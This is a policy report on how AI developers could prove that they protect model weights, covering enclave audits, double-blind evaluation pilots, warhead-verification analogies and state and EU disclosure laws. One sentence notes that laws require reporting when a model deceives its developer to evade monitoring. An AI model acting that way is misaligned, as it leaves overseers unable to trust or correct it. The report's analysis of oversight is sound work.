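*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which the enclave runs the test, then signs a record that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test. The record goes into a public log. When someone uses the model later, the enclave that runs it can attest that the weights have the same fingerprint, so a developer can't have one model tested and secretly sell another.

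They tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with published weights, which they had to compress further to fit it into an Amazon enclave. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs large models:

| Setting | Speed (tokens per second) | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
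| Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give a figure of 21.7, but by their own prices that is the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave relative to a GPU. They expect the overhead to fall to about five times on GPUs that support enclaves. They add that an audit can run on several makers' enclaves, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. This makes the result harder to fake but the weights easier to steal, because a thief needs to break only one of the enclaves.

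In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the privacy software PySyft, ran a pilot of the idea with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the partners used GPT-2 (a public model from 2019) and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for their real secrets. Agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving files and computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the code. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that this pilot missed the central goal because neither side had anything confidential at stake.

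In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a more serious trial in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum). Its closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered two sets of unpublished questions inside an enclave with a single NVIDIA GPU. The standards group MLCommons supplied one set for a test by the audit research institute AVERI, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied the other. Google couldn't see the questions, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

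The technical report, which Trask and colleagues wrote with staff from Google and most of its partners, describes several limitations. The design lets a developer hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google's software for running Gemini relied on private functions that weren't on an approved list, and replacing them would have taken too much work, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect everything. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the build requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so the evaluators had to trust Google for a step that was meant to make such trust unnecessary. The report gives the computing overhead as less than 5 percent, a figure that comes from NVIDIA rather than the pilot.

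The two pilots matter for weight security mainly because an auditor who can test a model this way does not need a copy of it. Neither pilot tested whether a thief could take the weights.

### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

Arms inspectors face a similar problem when they need to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead without seeing its design. The older solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the object and shows only a pass or a fail. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) argues that such devices greatly complicate inspections and are difficult to certify. The owner might have rigged the device to show a pass, or the inspectors might have rigged it to record the design.

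In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a way to check a warhead without recording its design. The owner presents a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and a second item that should match it. A beam of neutrons passes through each item onto a panel of detectors, where the neutrons leave bubbles. The pattern of bubbles would normally reveal the design, so the owner secretly preloads each panel with the negative of the expected pattern, putting more bubbles where fewer neutrons will arrive. If the item is genuine, the two patterns add up and the inspector sees the same count everywhere.

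An owner with a fake could preload one panel to match the fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which panel goes with which item. If the panels differ, they have a 50 percent chance of being paired with the wrong items, which makes a pattern appear. A cheating owner would go undetected through five rounds about 3 percent of the time. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

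The 2014 results came from computer simulations. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University and colleagues later compared physical objects this way. The method still requires a genuine reference warhead, and it can't show whether the owner has hidden other warheads.

An enclave is more like the older information barrier than the neutron test, because it processes the whole secret and releases only an answer. Its users have to trust the device, as arms inspectors did. Larkspur could still borrow the neutron test's use of random choice. It could commit to the settings of 10,000 servers and let an auditor pick 60 at random. Larkspur would open only those 60 commitments, and the auditor would compare them with the actual machines. If 5 percent of the servers had settings that broke the rules, the auditor would have about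 a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, and would see less than 1 percent of the settings. The auditor can't pick a server that Larkspur left off the list, just as an inspector can't test a hidden warhead.

### When the chip can't be trusted

Researchers broke attestation on several commercial chips in 2025, and some of their attacks required physical access to the server. A forged attestation report is worse than an ordinary security flaw, because it would make a thief's machine appear to be an approved enclave, and Larkspur's key service would send it the key. The thief would then need only the encrypted file, which Larkspur may have stored less carefully because it was encrypted.

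Manufacturers can repair some flaws with an update. The signed report includes the version of the chip's internal software, so a key service can withhold keys from any chip without the repair. This doesn't help if the flaw is in the hardware and no update can fix it, or if a thief has already decrypted the weights.

Physical attacks would matter less if Larkspur ran the model only in its own guarded buildings, but developers rent much of their computing power. Attestation defends well against a remote administrator but less well against the cloud companies' staff Habryka worried about, because they could have tools and time alone with the server. Apple says it does not rely solely on enclaves in Google's data centres. A developer protecting weights shouldn't either, and should also use guards, tamper switches and limits on outgoing data.

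### What a developer could prove

Both kinds of proof apply only to exact statements about files, programs or signatures, and many of the most important claims about weight security cannot be written that way.

| Claim | When Larkspur could prove it | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| We have not changed our control list since the audit | Now, with a commitment | Whether the list was accurate |
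| This server is running the published software | Now, with attestation | Flaws in the software or the chip |
| The auditor tested the same model that customers use | Now, for models that fit on one chip | Whether the test was any good |
| Two people approved every access in our log | Probably soon, with a zero-knowledge proof | Access that the log doesn't show |
| Only approved software can obtain the key to our largest model's weights | Later | Copies from before the system existed |
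| No unencrypted copy has left an enclave since training began | Later, and only for new models | Broken chips |
| No other copy exists anywhere | Probably never | |
| A crime syndicate would probably fail to steal the weights | Probably never | |
| No employee would help a thief | Probably never | |

Larkspur's largest model is harder to cover than a small one because it runs on many chips, and the links between them can also leak information. Trask and colleagues name large clusters as the next step. Developers would also have to replace or publish the private code that AVERI couldn't inspect. A company willing to pay could probably solve both of these engineering problems within a few years. Solving them would help auditors move towards AAL-4, the top of the assurance scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed, because some of the evidence would no longer pass through the company's staff.

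Hidden copies are a more basic problem, since no signature can show that a file doesn't exist somewhere else. Larkspur could come closest to showing this by training a new model inside enclaves from the start, with a key that never leaves them. Whether anyone had made a usable copy would then depend on what the software allowed, which outsiders can check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention this possibility but leave its design to other work. It wouldn't help with existing models, whose developers have already handled the weights unencrypted.

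Larkspur can also replace some claims about people with claims about software. It can't prove that its engineers are loyal, but it could prove that the key service releases a key only after two of them sign the request. Customers would then know that a single disloyal engineer couldn't get the key. To guard against two engineers conspiring, Larkspur still has to rely on background checks.

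## Confidential disclosure to governments, and what the law lets developers redact

Governments can run background checks that a private company can't, and many can demand documents that a company wouldn't publish. A developer could show its defences to officials in confidence, and everyone else could rely on the officials' verdict. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require frontier developers by law to describe how they protect model weights. Only the European rules routinely give officials a fuller account of those protections than the public gets.

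### Three American state laws

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, puts its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company.

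SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection. Larkspur could write that it protects its weights against amateurs, and it would comply as long as it did what it wrote. A court can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, since specific commitments are easier to violate.

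A developer may redact whatever it needs to in order to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction and keep the missing text for five years. The duty to explain is weaker than it sounds, because it applies only as far as the reasons for the redaction allow. Suppose that Larkspur's full framework contains this passage:

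*We limit outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte per second at three of the four sites that hold the weights. We have not yet installed the limit at the fourth.*

Larkspur could publish either of these versions:

| Published text | Note on the redaction | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| We limit outgoing traffic | Removed: the limit, the number of sites and one exception. Reason: cybersecurity | The control has a gap |
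| We limit outgoing traffic | Removed: technical details. Reason: cybersecurity | Nothing about the gap |

Larkspur could defend the second note by arguing that a thief would look for the exception. But without the word "exception", the published sentence might mislead readers, and the law forbids materially misleading statements. A court would have to decide which concern matters more. California doesn't require Larkspur to send the full text to any official, so perhaps nobody outside the company will ever compare it with the published version.

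New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's closely. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect in January 2027. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's wording on weights and redactions but requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which may consider making developers send it their frameworks. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

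The New York State Senate's first version of the law would have required developers to describe protections that reduce the risk of misuse or unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors". The amended law is less strict because it lets the company decide which attackers to consider.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may read the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the developer can require that this happen on its premises and can forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must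 publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

These arrangements suit weight security well, but the auditor checks only whether the developer complied with the law, which for weights mostly means following its own framework. If Larkspur's framework promises to "restrict access to the weights", and the auditor finds a list of 400 people who can copy them, Larkspur has arguably kept its promise. The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of frontier models, but not necessarily to anyone who knows how to break into a network. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting factories did in Gujarat. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result, but a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

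Illinois officials receive the same redacted report as the public. They can request access to the auditor's report, but the developer may redact that too. A separate clause exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to see some. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit. Larkspur should redact those names, because a spy could use them to choose whom to bribe.

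### The European documents

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. A Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Under the Code's security chapter, signatories state which attackers their protections should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, but the chapter doesn't specify how skilled an insider the company has to stop. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, a summary for security professionals, lists basic measures such as multi-factor authentication and a ban on shared accounts. The Code also requires an internal register of every device and place that holds unreleased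 weights. The register is more useful than most of the other measures because an unlisted copy can defeat both an audit and a cryptographic proof.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a fictional developer might comply with the Code. The developer promises to reach RAND's SL3 before it develops a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. METR chose SL3 itself, because the Code lets the company set the level. A model less capable than one anyone can download doesn't need the special protections for weights, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

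Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. They publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out anything that would weaken their security. European officials can therefore read more than Californian officials can, though the European rules may give the public less than California's do. Europeans can still read what a company publishes for California on its website.

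### A theft that injures nobody

Suppose Larkspur discovers in March that a foreign intelligence service copied the Larkspur-3 weights in January, and nobody has been hurt. In all three American states, the theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so Larkspur doesn't have to report it under these laws. It might have to under other laws. For example, a company listed on an American stock exchange must tell investors about a serious breach.

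The definition is odd because the same laws require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, even if no one is hurt. Larkspur could therefore have to report a model that tricks its staff but not a spy who does the same. By the time someone is injured, the thief may have had the weights for months, and Larkspur may be unable to tell that its model was used.

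The original text of New York's law would probably have covered the theft of model weights. The law firm Alston & Bird listed unauthorised disclosure of a model's weights among the events that could count as a safety incident, and developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. New York dropped that coverage when it adopted California's definition. Under the European Code, a signatory has five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

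| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the public can read about weight security | Redacted framework | Redacted framework, "in detail" | Redacted framework, redacted audit report and a summary | Summaries, where needed |
| What officials receive about it | Nothing more | Nothing more, unless the new office asks | Nothing more | Full framework and model reports |
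| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 | Not required, but the Commission can evaluate models |
| Must the developer report a theft that injures nobody? | No | No | No | Yes, if it has signed the Code |

The states will also publish yearly summaries of incidents, starting with California in 2027, without naming companies. If a summary mentioned one theft of weights among six developers, customers could only conclude that each had a one-in-six chance of being the victim, so the five unaffected companies would also come under suspicion.

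### The Commission's first requests

Until 2 August 2026 the AI Office could only talk to developers informally. The European Commission calls such talks its "first tool of choice" and planned to continue them. Since that date the office has also been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order a company to reduce a risk, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can fine a company up to €15 million, or up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover if that turnover is above €500 million.

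The Commission used these powers within a month. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets. In one, the Commission asked how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, how they use outside evaluators, and how they monitor released models. The other set concerned copyright and training data.

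Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave figures of about 20 for copyright and about 10 for security, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

Outsiders can infer very little about a company from whether it received a request. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible investigation. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the Commission had skipped some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

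In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). About six weeks after the first reports, the Commission had still not announced any findings about how well a company protects its weights.

The companies' answers should be more reliable than their blog posts, because the Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' word. Testing a model shows officials what it can do, but to judge whether it could be stolen, they would have to examine logs, staff permissions and data centres. The AI Act gives evaluators access to the model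 through its interface or other technical means, including source code, but doesn't mention visits to data centres.

### Federal assurance behind closed doors

The US federal government once required developers to disclose more about weight security than any of the three states does now. Under President Biden's October 2023 executive order, developers of the largest models had to tell the Department of Commerce who held the weights and which physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. In 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

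His administration later discussed a different arrangement with OpenAI and Anthropic. Semafor reported that the White House had a framework for assessing the cybersecurity risks of frontier models and didn't plan to publish the details. The White House would ask developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. The framework covers the damage a model could do to other people's computers, so the results wouldn't show how well a developer protects its weights, though a model found to be dangerous would need better protection.

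On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor could do valuable work under it, but if the findings go only to the company's board and one official, customers will learn little more than that an audit took place. They also can't assume that the audit covered theft, because none of the assessor agreements that OpenAI linked to the accord covers it.

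### Judging the judges

There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. The Semafor column argues that knowing early what new models can do helps the government attack and defend computer systems, and that the government would want to keep this private anyway. It also suggests that the secrecy hides very little, because nobody yet has a mature way to certify a model as safe. The case is stronger for weight security, because an official report on Larkspur's defences could show a thief where to start.

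Critics compare the framework with the regulation of medicines and cars, which doesn't use secret tests. In May, Hatheway (2026) criticised an earlier version of the plan in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, arguing that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight and that a working group designed with the companies under review isn't independent. She also noted that the government's existing testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

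The two sides are partly arguing about different secrets, because a regulator can publish its criteria and still withhold what it found at a particular company. Keeping the exact test questions secret makes sense when a developer could train a model to pass them. But a company that knows the criteria for weight security in advance still has to install the controls to meet them, which is what the regulator wants. RAND has already published 262 controls for SL3, so an official who assessed developers against that list would gain almost nothing by hiding it.

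The public also needs to know how often officials refuse approval. Suppose half of all developers have weak security. If officials approve every strong developer and 95 percent of the weak ones, an approved developer has a 51 percent chance of being strong, so approval is almost no evidence of good security. If they approve 90 percent of the strong and 20 percent of the weak, the chance is 82 percent. A yearly count of approvals and refusals wouldn't prove that officials judged correctly, but a regulator that had never refused anyone would deserve some suspicion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a similar count for its mock attacks.

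Someone outside the agency must also be able to read the secret part, because officials can restrict access to a finding so tightly that the people who should fix the problem don't see it, as happened after the 2025 airport tests. A legislative committee with cleared staff could ask for the full assessments of two or three developers each year and report publicly whether the agency's conclusions followed from them.

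### Peer reviews of nuclear security

Governments have some experience of reassuring one another about security measures they keep secret. Since the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has run peer reviews of how countries protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage. The reviews are voluntary, unlike the agency's better-known inspections, which check under binding agreements that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. A government invites a team of specialists from other countries, who typically spend about two weeks studying its laws, questioning its regulator and visiting one or more sites. They compare what they find with international guidance and write a confidential report for the host.

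The agency has carried out more than 100 of these missions. After each one, it usually issues a short press release, which may praise the host's commitment and mention that the team made recommendations, without listing them. Some governments disclose more, as Canada did when it published an edited version of the report on its 2015 mission. The agency also collects good practices from the missions in a database for other countries, so useful ideas can spread without anyone revealing a country's weaknesses.

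At a summit in 2014, 35 countries promised to host peer reviews periodically. This made it more normal to let foreigners inspect nuclear defences, which governments had long treated as a purely national matter. Hosts also received advice from people with no stake in the local bureaucracy. It is much harder to say whether the reviews prevented any thefts, because countries that invite reviewers may take security more seriously to begin with, and thefts of dangerous material are too rare for a useful comparison.

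The missions also cover only civilian sites, while more than four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable material is in military or other non-civilian programmes. Military sites can have serious weaknesses that foreign governments don't know about. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of the building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium, known as the "Fort Knox of uranium". Investigators later found broken cameras and guards who had grown used to false alarms. Foreign governments learned of these problems only because the intruders wanted publicity. Any government that had trusted America's assurances about the site would have been wrong about its security, even if the officials giving those assurances believed them.

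A similar scheme for AI could begin by reviewing the regulators. Reviewers from allied countries would ask how often officials visit a developer, who does the testing, what happens when a company fails a test, and whether anyone checks the repairs. They could learn that a regulator had two security specialists and had never visited a data centre without seeing a list of Larkspur's controls.

The larger difficulty is choosing reviewers. Most countries that send nuclear experts abroad do not plan to steal the host's uranium, but in AI, the governments with the best security specialists are also the most likely to mount the state operations in RAND's two highest attacker classes. American and Chinese officials would be very unlikely to let each other's reviewers study their frontier developers' defences. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem in arms control, where the monitor is also a possible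 attacker. Peer review may therefore work among allies but fail between rivals, who most need the reassurance.

### Secrets in government hands

A government that collects developers' security plans creates a new target for thieves. In January 2024 an intruder got into an online system run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which American chemical plants had used to send the government their vulnerability assessments and site security plans. The agency found no evidence that the intruder had copied anything, but it warned the companies that someone might have read their files.

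The risk of a leak increases with each office that keeps a copy. If five agencies each have an independent 3 percent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks is about 14 percent. A single theft from a shared archive could also expose six developers at once. Before passing on incident reports, California's officials must "strongly consider" the risk to a developer's cybersecurity, while New York's office "may consider" it.

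Officials can reduce the danger by reading the most sensitive documents at the developer's office, as Illinois lets developers require of auditors, and taking away only their conclusions. The AI Act limits officials to information they strictly need and requires them to protect it. Testing models through a connection to the developer's servers leaves the weights where they are. If officials instead load the weights onto the Commission's test machines, those machines need the same protection as Larkspur's.

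Officials may also lack the expertise to judge what they read. At the European Commission's AI Office, 40 of the 140 staff work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). That is about four people for each of the roughly ten companies that received security questions, and they have to cover biological weapons and loss of control as well as theft. Virkkunen has acknowledged that advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate and that the work needs expertise and time. California and Illinois send incident reports to their emergency-management agencies, which may be less prepared for espionage than for natural disasters. New York's choice of its financial regulator is more promising, because that agency has supervised the cybersecurity of banks since 2017.

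Intelligence agencies know most about how states break into networks, but an agency that learns of a flaw in storage software may want to keep it secret for its own operations abroad instead of telling every developer to fix it. Governments that use such agencies to assess weight security should give the final decision to someone whose main task is defence.

Officials in another country may give little weight to even a competent, careful assessment. The Commission doesn't want to rely on American companies' word, and has no obvious reason to rely on the White House's. European financial authorities can recognise one another's tests of banks because they follow the same published rules. The American framework is unpublished, so foreign officials have no such basis for comparison.

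Secrecy could even stop a US state from recognizing a federal framework. Illinois will let a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least equivalent, including on independent audits. Its emergency agency must name the federal documents on its website, which would be hard to do for a framework that the White House won't publish.
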